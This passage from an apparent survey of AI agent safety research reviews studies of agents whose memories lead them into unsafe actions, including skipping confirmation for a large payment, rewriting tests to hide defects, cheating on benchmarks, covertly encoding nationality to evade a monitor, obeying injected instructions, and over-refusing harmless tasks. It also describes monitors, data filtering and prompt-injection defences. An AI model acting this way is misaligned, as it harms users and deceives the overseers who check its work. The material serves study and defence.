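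A larger test used 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. For each case, the researchers wrote six memories by hand, three of successes and three of failures. None of the seven models acted unsafely without the memories, but with them the average rate of unsafe behavior was 71.8%. GPT-5 did best and Gemini 2.5 Pro worst. In a medical case, the agent told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply, because reassurance had scored well before. The caution about treating memories as reference reduced the average rate to 51.4%.

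These rates are probably a poor guide to how ordinary service agents behave, because the set-up strongly favours the bad outcome. The instructions in the customer service cases name the agent "CS-Optimizer-9000" and define success as a satisfaction score of at least 90. In the published prompt for a simulated customer, the customer gives a high score only if the agent lies about a drone. The experiment shows that leading models of 2025 would follow a misleading record even where the right action was obvious without it, but it does not measure how often real customers would produce such a record.

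Once an agent has found a shortcut, it tends to keep using it. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with the earlier games still in view and the answer in a hidden file. Three models often played several games before opening the file, and after that they almost always opened it again. Two others, Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5, never opened it. The repetition is partly unsurprising, because once a model has found the file, its location is visible in the earlier games.

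### Harmless experience and harmful requests

The refund agent learned from a bad decision that somebody rewarded. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested whether safety also declines when every past task is harmless. In their set-up the agent condenses each trajectory and its feedback into a short unit of experience and stores it in a memory M. Given a new task x, it retrieves the relevant units M(x) and places them next to the task:

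y = π_θ([x; M(x)])

Here π_θ is the model with fixed weights and y is its output, so any change in conduct has to come through the input.

Agents built their memory from 812 harmless web tasks on imitation shops, forums and similar sites, or from 269 harmless household chores in a simulated home. The researchers then gave them harmful tasks from three benchmarks: 100 from BrowserART, 657 from the web part of Agent-SafetyBench, and 269 household tasks from SafeAgentBench. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded before and after the agents built their memory.

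| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 → 50.0 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 → 23.0 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 → 61.0 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 → 53.0 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0 → 76.0 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.0 → 73.0 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
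| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 → 77.0 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

All 21 rates went up, which is more convincing than any single increase. Some increases are small, with Claude's on BrowserART amounting to six more tasks out of 100 and several on Agent-SafetyBench to about two points. GPT-4o judged the outcomes, including its own, though the researchers report that its judgments correlated strongly with those of people.

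In a second version, the agents kept adding to their memory as they worked. Attack success rose early and then stayed high. For one agent, it rose from about 52% to just over 55% over more than 800 steps, a lasting but modest increase.

### Is the content to blame?

Adding memories makes the input longer, and length alone can degrade a model's performance. To test for this, Zhao and colleagues removed the memories and padded the standing instructions to the same total length without changing their meaning. If length were the cause, the padded agents should have been about as unsafe as those with memories.

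Padding mostly did not make the agents less safe. On BrowserART, GPT-4o went from 37% to 51% with memories but only to 38% with padding, and DeepSeek-V3.2 went from 48% to 64% with memories but only to 49% with padding. The other three models behaved much the same way. In the household setting, two of the five models were safer with padding than at the start. This is good evidence that length did not cause the loss of safety.

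The comparison with the padded version is slightly weaker evidence that the content of the memories caused the change in conduct, because the padded version lacks the short passage that introduces the memories in the household examples. That passage contains instructions to discuss whether each memory is useful "and then take action". A stricter control would keep the passage and fill it with irrelevant notes. A different experiment partly addresses this weakness, since agents that retrieved seven or nine memories behaved worse than agents that retrieved one or three. Together, the two results suggest that the content is the most likely cause.

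Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that records of finished tasks show an agent how to act but never when to refrain. One household agent had a note, harmless in itself, about the importance of "identifying and activating key components", such as lighting. When asked to turn on a candle and put it in a cabinet, the agent cited the note as relevant because the candle had to be activated first, and it planned the whole sequence.

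Three annotators examined the cases in which memories had turned a safe response into an unsafe one and assigned each a main cause. For GPT-4o on BrowserART, 45% of these cases involved remembered actions that are dangerous only in some settings, as with the candle, and 50% involved general routines such as "open, then place". In the remaining 5%, the agent had previously failed to produce a usable plan, and its memories corrected the format.

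That last group is larger in the household setting, where it reached 38.9% for Claude. These agents may have become better at finishing what they started without becoming more willing to do harm. A measure of attack success combines willingness and skill, which call for different remedies.

### Storing refusals as well

If an agent's records of its past actions make it less safe, a possible remedy is to store refusals too. Zhao and colleagues added 50 harmful tasks to an agent's history and controlled what it remembered about them. When it remembered only carrying them out, attack success kept rising. When it remembered refusing some or all of them, attack success stayed lower, but the agent completed fewer harmless tasks because it began refusing those as well.

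A count of refusals is a poor measure of safety, because a model can refuse many harmless tasks and still complete unsafe ones. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with tools, scores unsafe completions and needless refusals separately. Mistral Large 3 had 58% unsafe completions and 33% needless refusals, while Llama 3.3 70B had 7% unsafe completions and completed 97% of the harmless tasks. A single refusal can also mislead, because the model may fail on another run. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 3% of cases when tested once, and in 8% when tested five times and any failure counted. Most of the evidence about self-evolving agents comes from tests that give the agent a harmful request and check whether it complies, so it is less informative about agents that do harm during ordinary work.

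### Results on the models of 2026

The models in the two main studies date mostly from 2024 and 2025. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), from Princeton and Anthropic, is the closest test on newer models, and it examines ordinary work. An agent begins with a minor chore, such as deleting old benchmark results. It asks for confirmation, and the user replies that there is no need to check. The agent then writes itself a note. One note recorded that the user disliked being consulted before deletions and other actions, and ended with "Just proceed."

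In a new session, the agent with this note was asked to apply a payment configuration that would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account. It did so in all ten runs. Without the note, it asked first every time. Liang and colleagues distinguish the situations covered by the original exchange from those covered by the note. Judges rated 93% of 599 such notes as broader than the user's instruction. Narrower notes might not be enough, however, because notes the judges rated as narrow led to nearly as many unsafe actions. The researchers suggest that a note should record the task, the occasion and who gave the permission.

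In another experiment, agents first made ten legitimate repairs to outdated software tests. They then received programs with a broken safeguard, such as a faulty access check or data-retention rule, and a correct test that caught the defect. An agent hides the defect if it changes the test until the program passes. The table shows both results as percentages, without and with the agent's own notes.

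| Model | Unsafe actions, everyday tasks | Unsafe actions, coding tasks | Defects hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4 → 79.0 | 0.6 → 81.3 | 11.0 → 78.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.6 → 57.6 | 0.4 → 49.4 | 12.0 → 76.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.9 → 39.1 | 5.5 → 38.3 | 3.2 → 82.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.3 → 16.1 | 1.3 → 15.2 | 5.0 → 41.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.3 → 4.8 | 0.4 → 5.0 | 0.0 → 5.3 |

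For the last column, the researchers ran the altered tests to see whether they still caught the defect, so those results don't depend on an AI judge. GPT-5.6, the only model from another company, went from 36% to 96% on that measure.

Fable 5 is somewhat more susceptible than the table suggests, where it looks nearly immune. In the defect test, a separate safety classifier ended 39% of the sessions in which Fable 5 had notes, and without those sessions its rate is 8.7%. In a benchmark of programming tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, its cheating rate rose only from 18% to 19% overall, but from 22% to 34% among the runs it finished. Fable 5 also overcorrected. After users complained that earlier feedback had missed their errors, its notes led it to find flaws in 54% of sound arguments. Without notes, no model had done so in more than 4%.

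Greater ability did not reliably limit cheating either. In the same cheating benchmark, notes raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, while the rate of the weaker Sonnet 4.6 rose by only four percentage points.

Liang and colleagues scripted the chores and chose later tasks that the user had not allowed. Their percentages show how easily the failure occurs under those conditions but don't estimate how often it happens to customers.

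Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report a partly contrary result in *Practice Makes Unsafe*. They tested four existing agents, Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw, with several methods for saving past work as "skills", or written procedures. Using existing agents brings the test closer to deployed products, although all four ran on one model, MiniMax-M2.7. Each agent did nine malicious tasks and nine related harmless ones, then three harmless tasks in a new session that kept only its skills. In one example, a user asked for a script that sends configuration files to an outside address and asked for it to be saved as the standard. A later user who asked only for the standard scripts received that one.

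On average, the agents did harm in 13.1% of the final tasks, but this fell to 1.5% when Mao and colleagues replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones. So in their experiment, harmless experience led to little harm. However, in a separate test of two combinations of agent and method, harm averaged 16.0% with no malicious tasks at all. The AI judging seems reliable, since a second judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 93.56% of a sample, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other.

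This conflicts less with the earlier studies than it appears to. Zhao and colleagues measured whether agents comply with harmful requests, whereas the final tasks here were harmless, and a clean agent had already completed them safely. An agent may well become more willing to comply with harmful requests while still handling harmless ones safely. Liang and colleagues did find harm in ordinary work after harmless sessions, but those sessions involved a specific habit, such as not asking, that suited the original chore but not the later task. A routine that is safe wherever the agent may use it is much less likely to cause harm.

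## Limits on what an agent may learn from

A harmless task can teach an agent a habit that causes harm later, so screening its experience for malice isn't enough. Researchers and developers have proposed broader restrictions. Some remove dangerous subjects from the training data or keep an agent from studying the people around it. Others restrict the feedback that shapes its behavior, or control when new experience begins to affect the agent and for how long.

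### Dangerous subjects in the training data

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict an enormous body of text. Developers usually deal with dangerous knowledge afterwards, for example by training the model to refuse certain requests. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep Ignorance* that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, consistently defeat existing techniques. They tried instead to leave the knowledge out from the start.

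The test case was biology that might help someone make a weapon. The researchers used a language model to compile a list of telltale terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Software then searched the whole training set and flagged any document with two or more of these terms. The stricter of two filters removed every flagged document, about 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The looser filter, used in the last phase of training, sent flagged documents to a small classifier that restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

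The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, with and without the filters, and gave them multiple-choice questions on the material the filters removed. They first had to fix the test, because always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%. In a harder version, where the model couldn't compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. They were not noticeably worse at other subjects.

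O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the missing text. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as the best existing safeguards. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, so the computing power required would not deter a serious attacker. The cost of good training material might, since the documents and the accompanying test reportedly cost more than $200,000 to produce.

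Larger models may be easier to restrict by filtering their training data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens about medicine instead of whole documents, which did less damage to the models' abilities in other subjects for the same loss of medical ability. The method worked better on larger models, and the largest performed in medicine roughly like an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing power.

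An agent that can search the web can get around much of the filtering of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the relevant abstract was included in their input. A second safeguard, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of a dangerous topic, and it stopped models from using the abstracts. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

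The researchers reply that a person with the same search tool could find the text without the model's help. That is a fair answer for a chatbot that only looks up facts, but less so for an agent that can combine what it finds and act on it. The researchers add that the weakness could be useful, because a company that keeps its model's weights private could leave dual-use knowledge out of the model and keep it in a database that only trusted users' sessions can reach. A harness could then grant or refuse the model an ability by controlling access to the database.

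### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the ability to hack

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried filtering on one of the strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more training. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot's engineers noticed that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as this extra training increased. They traced the improvement to security material in the general data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning that followed. For the public release they removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

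Moonshot's test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has three attempts to make the program run code of its choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |
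| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Without the cuts, the new model would have gained 57.2 points over its predecessor. The cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. They also doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, which might matter to an attacker with only one attempt but matters little to one who can keep trying.

According to Maier, Moonshot said it did not want an open model to advance what any AI could do in hacking, and it ranked K3.1 Pro behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Outside testing roughly supports this. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports results on three simulated networks. The filtered model performed about as well as a leading closed model from June 2026, a level no open-weight model had reached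 before. Neither model completed the hardest network.

Filtering removed most of one ability and very little of another. Timing may be part of the reason, since O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the first day of training, whereas Moonshot began with a model that already solved a third of the tasks. The subject probably matters too. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that come from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests. In other experiments, models that never saw toxic text were sometimes easier to trick than models that had.

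Hacking is a skill rather than a set of facts or a tendency. It draws on the ability to read a program closely and work out what it will do with unexpected input, and Moonshot kept the tasks that teach this ability because customers want it. The result supports Yudkowsky's doubt that designers could remove a dangerous ability without harming related useful ones. A developer can probably withhold a recipe, but withholding a skill that grows out of programming would mean giving up some programming ability, which companies selling coding agents have little reason to do.

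### Knowledge of people

Yudkowsky has proposed keeping an advanced AI from learning about minds. His "behaviorist genie" would carry out tasks for its users but could model people, other AIs and perhaps itself only in shallow detail. The hope is that a system that can't predict how its operators think also can't manipulate them. It could still be extremely capable with physical objects and technology.

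Simply hiding data about people from such a system would not be enough, because a powerful reasoner can work out a great deal from a few clues. A more ambitious scheme therefore restricts what the agent may compute. Imagine an agent that designs a cancer treatment and a person who approves or rejects its plans. Before the agent runs a computation c, an overseer program estimates how much the result would help to predict that person's answers. If K is everything the agent has computed so far and U is the overseer's uncertainty about the answers, the overseer permits c only when

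U(K) − U(K with the result of c) ≤ ε

for some small ε. The agent could then think as hard as it liked about proteins while learning almost nothing about the person.

The most basic reason the scheme fails is that a plan is useful only if people would want it, so an agent that searches for a good plan learns what its approver is likely to accept. If the overseer forbids this learning, the agent can't help anyone, but if the overseer makes an exception for it, the agent can look for plans that will win approval whether or not they are good.

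The overseer also gives information away, because the agent learns from each refusal that the forbidden computation would have revealed something about people. Perversely, an overseer that already knows a person very well approves everything under this rule, since no computation can add much to its knowledge. As K grows, the overseer also needs more time just to read it, and with more time to think, it may find that results it once approved as harmless are revealing in combination.

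Even a perfect overseer might not prevent manipulation. A simple program with many records of human behaviour can find messages that manipulate people without containing a detailed model of a mind. An agent can also harm people without understanding them. If the agent asks to run a dangerous program, the overseer's question about human answers may not reveal the danger.

These objections concern a hypothetical superintelligence, but the first also applies to present agents. Language models learn from text that people wrote, much of it about what other people think and want. Filtering out all such text would leave very little to train on. A firm can, however, withhold information about particular people. A bookkeeping agent doesn't need to read the finance director's private messages, and without them it has less information it could use to persuade her.

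### Approval in place of results

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its actions, and it credits an early action with rewards that arrive much later. The model can therefore learn a first step whose only purpose is to help a later step earn more reward. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) call this multi-step reward hacking when the designers would not have wanted the result. Developers can correct the reward if they notice the problem, but the researchers wanted a method that works even if nobody notices it.

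The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At step i, in situation sᵢ, an agent trained in the ordinary way learns the action aᵢ that maximises

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …]

where r is the reward, γ is a discount on later rewards, and E averages over the ways the task might continue. MONA maximises

r_I(sᵢ, aᵢ) + r_A(sᵢ, aᵢ)

The first term, r_I, is the immediate reward. The term r_A replaces all later rewards. It is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task, made without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

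In one experiment, a model based on Gemini 1.5 Flash assessed invented loan applications. It had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it based only on the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewriting. The researchers designed the data so that the correct decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and the applicant's nationality every time. The model could therefore decide about 70% of cases correctly without using nationality, and all of them by covertly encoding nationality in the rewritten text.

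Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to encode applicants' nationality in its tone. It made better decisions than an agent could without knowing the nationality, yet its penalties from the monitor stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. For a Welsh teacher, whom the rigged data marked for acceptance, it described her finances as healthy. For an English teacher with identical figures, it wrote that her margin was extremely low and needed careful consideration. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the agent's score fell sharply.

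The MONA agent received the same rewards, but its score did not depend on the nationality. It did about as well as possible without the forbidden information. Coded language in the first step leads to reward only in the second step, and MONA gives the first step no credit for that reward.

MONA can even produce better work than ordinary training. In another experiment, the agent wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but very easy tests. It scored higher than the MONA agent on its own tests but lower on a separate set that the researchers had withheld.

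The usual drawback is that the agent can't learn a good plan that its overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which expert players at first thought was a blunder. An agent trained for their approval would probably never have learned it. For this reason, and because people could still catch most reward hacking, the researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025.

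How well MONA works also depends on the overseer. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reuses a small simulated world from the original MONA work, where an agent earns a point for pushing a box into a hole and can cheat by blocking the camera that watches the hole. Ordinary training led to cheating 91.5% of the time, and MONA with a perfect overseer led to none. In small pilot runs, the best overseer that had learned from data also prevented all the cheating, but this was not much of an advance because the agent did what its designers intended only 11.9% of the time.

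Trying to improve the overseer by letting it see results brings the problem back. Farquhar and colleagues based approval for the rewritten loan application on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from it, and the agent soon learned to send its coded signals to the copy.

MONA also does not prevent tricks that take a single step. An agent can still learn to use flattery that earns a high score immediately, or to persuade the overseer that a poor action is a good one. The customer service agent that learned to give undeserved refunds needed only one step, so a shorter horizon would not have helped. Having a supervisor judge whether the refund was due, before the customer left a rating, might have helped.

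### Visible reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it for signs of trouble. A common proposal is that developers should not penalise this reasoning in training, even if the monitor finds a plan to cheat. Training would score only the model's answers and actions. The monitor could raise an alarm or stop an action, but its findings would never affect the reward.

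The argument is that penalizing a model for writing down a plan may make it give up the plan, or keep the plan and stop writing it down, and the score is the same in both cases. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria. They imagine an agent that discovers it can make money by emailing ransomware. A scanner would catch the malicious code at first, but an agent trained against the scanner might learn to compress the code until the scanner missed it.

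Their loan experiment is weaker evidence of this than it seems. The agent hid its use of nationality from a monitor that punished any mention of it, but it also used a code when the researchers reversed the sign of the penalty by mistake, so that the monitor rewarded mentions of nationality. The penalty can't have taught the agent to hide its reasoning in that run. The researchers suspect that the model was already reluctant to discuss nationality before the experiment began. The reward for good decisions, combined with this habit from earlier training, was enough to produce the code.

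This suggests that leaving the monitor out of the reward won't by itself keep the reasoning informative. It doesn't refute the proposal, because rewarding a model for looking innocent is still unwise. Farquhar and colleagues conclude instead that a monitor may influence training, but only together with a short horizon like MONA's, unless the developer will tolerate hidden reasoning.

A developer that refrains from training against a model's reasoning also gives up a direct way to remove bad patterns it sees there. It has to use another method, such as better training data or a reward that is harder to cheat.

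### When learning takes effect

The most common limit on when an agent may learn is to freeze its weights. The developer trains, tests and releases a model, and nothing users do afterwards changes its weights. Drexler's self-driving car works this way. The model stays the same as the one the developer tested, but the agent can still change through its memory, as the refund agent did.

A developer that wants its model to learn from use can collect experience for a while, train a new version on it and test that version before release. Kimi K3.1 Pro shows the advantage of updating in batches, although Moonshot doesn't say that the extra training drew on customers' use. The model's hacking ability improved in a single new version, so the company had an obvious point at which to measure the gain, remove some data and measure again. A model that updated itself after every task could have made the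 same gain without giving its developer an obvious time to test for it.

Tests before release can still miss a slow decline in safety, such as the one Shao and colleagues measured during self-training. A developer that checked only whether each version was about as safe as the last might approve each small decline. Comparing each version with the original as well would catch the cumulative decline, at least for the kinds of behaviour the tests cover.

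Memory needs its own limits. One option is to make notes expire after a fixed time or number of tasks. This stops a bad lesson from lasting for years, but it doesn't prevent damage in the next session, as happened with the "Just proceed" note. Expiry also removes good notes. If a bookkeeping agent has noted that a supplier once sent forged invoices, the firm would want it to keep that note longer than one naming last week's temporary clerk.

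The stricter option is to give agents no memory by default. *The Family of “Least X” Principles* recommends this, except for components that need a history, such as a forecaster that has to know how accurate its past forecasts were. It would also deny components any statistics about their own earlier runs. The evidence for this default is fairly good, because agents without notes were safer in nearly every comparison in the previous section. But users would have to repeat their corrections and preferences every time, which many would rather not do.

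Most commercial products keep the model's weights fixed but let its memory grow. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory of past conversations in 2024, and Anthropic gave Claude one in 2025. Programming agents such as Claude Code and Codex read files of standing instructions at the start of a session, and an agent with permission to edit those files can change what it will read next time. Developers test the weights more thoroughly than any other part of the agent, and may not test the changing memory and instruction files at all.

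### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can best check a limit on a model when they have the model itself. Anyone can download the models that O'Brien and colleagues released, repeat their attacks and try stronger ones. The researchers acknowledge that such tests give only a lower bound on what a determined attacker could extract. Even so, long resistance to retraining is better evidence that a model lacks some knowledge than a refusal to answer is. Outsiders can also easily compare the published weights with an earlier copy to confirm that nothing has changed.

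Outsiders can measure how well a released model hacks without knowing how its developer trained it. NIST, the US standards agency, published a score of 32% for Kimi K3 on a separate test called ExploitBench, and AISI tested its successor. Nobody outside Moonshot can confirm that the data removal lowered the score by 9.5 points, because doing so requires the version the company didn't release. For someone defending a network, the model's remaining ability matters more than the size of the reduction.

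Closed models require more trust from their customers. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their training data, but none had explained precisely what they removed or how well the filtering worked. Customers who use a model over the internet also can't inspect its weights. Running the same test every month would reveal a large change in the model but could easily miss a small one.

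Limits on feedback are the hardest to verify. An outsider can test for a known kind of cheating by changing one detail, as Farquhar and colleagues did with nationality, but this shows only how the agent behaves, not what its training rewarded. If a developer trained on a model's visible reasoning, the finished product carries no reliable sign of it. Unless an auditor has access to the training records, the public must rely on what the developer says.

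Limits on memory are easier to enforce, provided the user controls the harness. A firm that runs its own bookkeeping agent can read the notes, delete them and confirm that the next session starts without them. A firm that rents its agent from a provider can see only the notes the provider chooses to display.

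## Which messages an agent may treat as instructions

A message can do harm even if an agent learns nothing from it, because the agent may act on it at once. For example, a bookkeeping agent's input might contain the firm's standing instructions, a request from the bookkeeper and emails from suppliers. The suppliers have no right to direct the agent, but it would be useless if it ignored their emails, since their invoices determine how much it should pay.

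### Why a model has no built-in boundary

Older software had a similar problem. In an SQL injection, an attacker types part of a database command into a form that asks for a name, and the database runs it. The usual remedy is to send the command and the name to the database separately, so that nothing in the name can become part of the command. Processors likewise check a marking on a region of memory, rather than its contents, to decide whether the contents may run as a program.

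Bhattarai and Vu (2026) argue in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* that language models have no equivalent. The harness tracks where each piece of the input came from, but the model applies the same learned computation to every token. The markers that show where a user's message begins are tokens too, and a web page can contain imitations of them.

A harness can reserve the real markers of a message's source for its own use, so that a web page can only imitate them in ordinary text. But the model learned from examples how much weight to give a marker, and nothing guarantees that it will do so correctly in text it has never seen.

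Bhattarai and Vu define the missing property, command–data separation, with a function that labels every input:

prov: I → {command, data}

A trusted part of the system, outside the model, must compute this function, and it must meet three conditions:

- The source is unforgeable. The label depends on how an input arrived, for example through an authenticated connection, and never on its wording. A rule that treats anything resembling a system message as a command fails, because anyone can write such a message.
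- The system can check the label before it executes anything, and an attacker's input can't change the label.
- There is no bypass. An input labelled as data can't cause any operation that the system reserves for commands.

In the bookkeeping example, the harness could label the bookkeeper's request as a command because it came through her login, and label every email as data. If only commands may cause payments, no email can cause one, however persuasive it is.

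The third condition is much harder to meet than the other two. A harness can easily record where each message came from, but once the model has read the messages together and proposed a payment, the proposal doesn't show whether the bookkeeper or an invoice prompted it. The designer also has to decide what to reserve for commands. If the payment amount is reserved, the agent can't take it from the invoice, and the bookkeeper has to type it in.

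### Training a model to rank its sources

The most common approach leaves the text mixed and trains the model to rank it by source. OpenAI researchers proposed such an instruction hierarchy in 2024, with the model following the higher-ranked source when instructions conflict. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the company's first published specification, gives that year's ranking as platform, developer, user and tool. The model was to treat instructions inside quoted text or tool outputs only as information.

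OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by five levels of authority. From highest to lowest, these are root rules, which nobody can override; instructions in OpenAI's system messages; developer instructions; user instructions; and guidelines, which context can override. Tool outputs, quoted text, attachments and the model's own earlier messages have no authority unless someone with authority delegates it to them.

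Delegated authority can be partial. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop's developer passes on a customer's written preferences and tells the model to use them for style only. In those preferences, the customer asks the model to thank them for shopping there and to grant any shipping discount they want. The model should thank the customer but refuse the discount.

A user can also implicitly give a document authority to instruct an agent. Someone who asks a coding agent to add a feature presumably wants it to follow the project's AGENTS file, which contains instructions for such agents. OpenAI tells the model to ignore instructions in tool outputs that are clearly unrelated to the task and to follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk. If an instruction might be intended but could have serious side effects, the model should ask the user. For example, a user might tell an agent to follow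 the security procedures on the company's wiki, where an intruder has added a step that turns off two-factor authentication. The user delegated authority to that page, but the model should still check before taking that step.

These rules depend heavily on the model's judgment. OpenAI describes the user role as partly "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". If a developer pastes a web page into a user message without quotation marks, the page has the user's authority, and the model has to guess from the content where the user's words end. The condition of an unforgeable source rules out relying on content in this way.

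*Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, names three kinds of principal, or parties whose instructions Anthropic's Claude models should give weight to: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on the models, and the users. It generally favors good judgment over strict rules, but acknowledges that clear rules make a model harder to manipulate, which matters a good deal for an agent that regularly reads email from strangers.

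### How often models obey injected text

Both documents describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully match its specification. The measured shortfall depends on how the models are tested. Testing with a fixed list of injections mostly measures resistance to that list, whereas an adaptive attacker studies a defence and changes the text until something works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) applied adaptive attacks to published defences against prompt injection and found that stronger attacks got past them. A defence that rarely fails on a fixed list may therefore offer little protection against an adaptive attacker.

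In *PIPES*, Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh (2026) ran an adaptive test on agents that order food, book travel, shop and manage software projects. The attacker, a language model, controlled one piece of the text that a tool returned. It had up to ten attempts and saw the agent's reasoning after each failure. When the agents had no added defence, the attacker succeeded in 84.7% of cases against Gemma 4 31B, a mid-sized open model, and in 21.6% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

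Training has evidently made some models much harder to trick than others. The rates are only a rough guide to real attacks, though. An outsider seldom sees an agent's reasoning but can make more than ten attempts, perhaps with help from a stronger model.

Simple additions to the input help only a little against injected instructions. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* compares defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024. Marking untrusted text, or repeating the user's request after it, reduced successful attacks by at most 28%. A detector for injected text reduced them by 86%, but the agent's success on harmless tasks fell from 69.0% to 41.5%.

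### Tracing an action to its source

Another approach asks who supplied the text that led to an action. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* calls the corresponding requirement source authorisation and defines it with two idealised functions. For an action a, I(a) is the set of inputs that functioned as instructions for it. For an input x, L(x) is the set of sources x came from. If S is the set of sources that the system has authenticated, source authorisation requires that

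L(x) ⊆ S for every x in I(a)

A harness can approximate L by keeping records, at least until the model blends several sources into a summary. Nobody knows how to compute I reliably, which the framework describes as an open problem in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The framework also says that influence is a matter of degree, although its definition of I classes each input as either an instruction or not.

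Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Guides the Agent?*, estimate I from attention weights, the numbers that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. Their system, AttnLocate, keeps only the weights that connect the proposed tool call to outside text and averages them across the model, emphasizing layers about two-thirds of the way through. A small neural network then marks the passage that most likely guided the call. Ordinary software looks up who supplied that passage and flags the call if the source lacks the authority for it.

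In tests on ten configurations of open models with up to about 14 billion parameters, AttnLocate caught an average of 93.4% of unauthorised calls and wrongly flagged 6.7% of the others. Detection fell from 97.2% on the shortest inputs to 85.7% on those longer than 2,048 tokens, and a working agent's input is often far longer than that. Gao and colleagues report no test against an attacker who tries to evade the detector. AttnLocate needs access to the model's internal workings, so a firm that rents a closed model couldn't run it, though the model's provider could.

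### Checking what a source may assert

An attacker can manipulate an agent with false information, without giving it an instruction. In an example from Kariyappa and colleagues, a user asks for noodles from the highest-rated restaurant. One restaurant, rated 3.9, uses the descriptive tags it controls on its own listing to claim that its platform rating is now 4.9. The agent accepts the claim and orders there instead of from a rival rated 4.5. A second model that reviews the order detects no problem, because the order matches both the request and the false rating.

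PIPES screens what a tool returns before the agent reads it. Software divides the response into parts and records who controls each one. A language model then checks whether each part contains the kind of information expected from it, and whether it contradicts a more trusted source. For example, a restaurant's tags may describe its food but may not set its rating. For emails and web pages, what is expected depends on why the agent opened them. If an agent opens an inbox to find a login code from GitHub, the email it reads should contain a code and come from GitHub.

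Kariyappa and colleagues compared PIPES with three other defences and reran the adaptive attacker against each. One of these, the action guardrail, is a model that reviews every proposed tool call. PromptArmor removes passages that look like injections, and DRIFT plans the task in advance, removes injections and checks each call against the plan. The table averages the results over six groups of tasks. The last two columns show how well the agents did without an attack.

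| Defence | Attacks succeeded, Gemma (%) | Attacks succeeded, Luna (%) | Harmless tasks, Gemma (%) | Harmless tasks, Luna (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7 | 21.6 | 90.6 | 84.0 |
| Action guardrail | 21.0 | 14.8 | 82.5 | 76.2 |
| PromptArmor | 33.7 | 10.7 | 91.2 | 83.6 |
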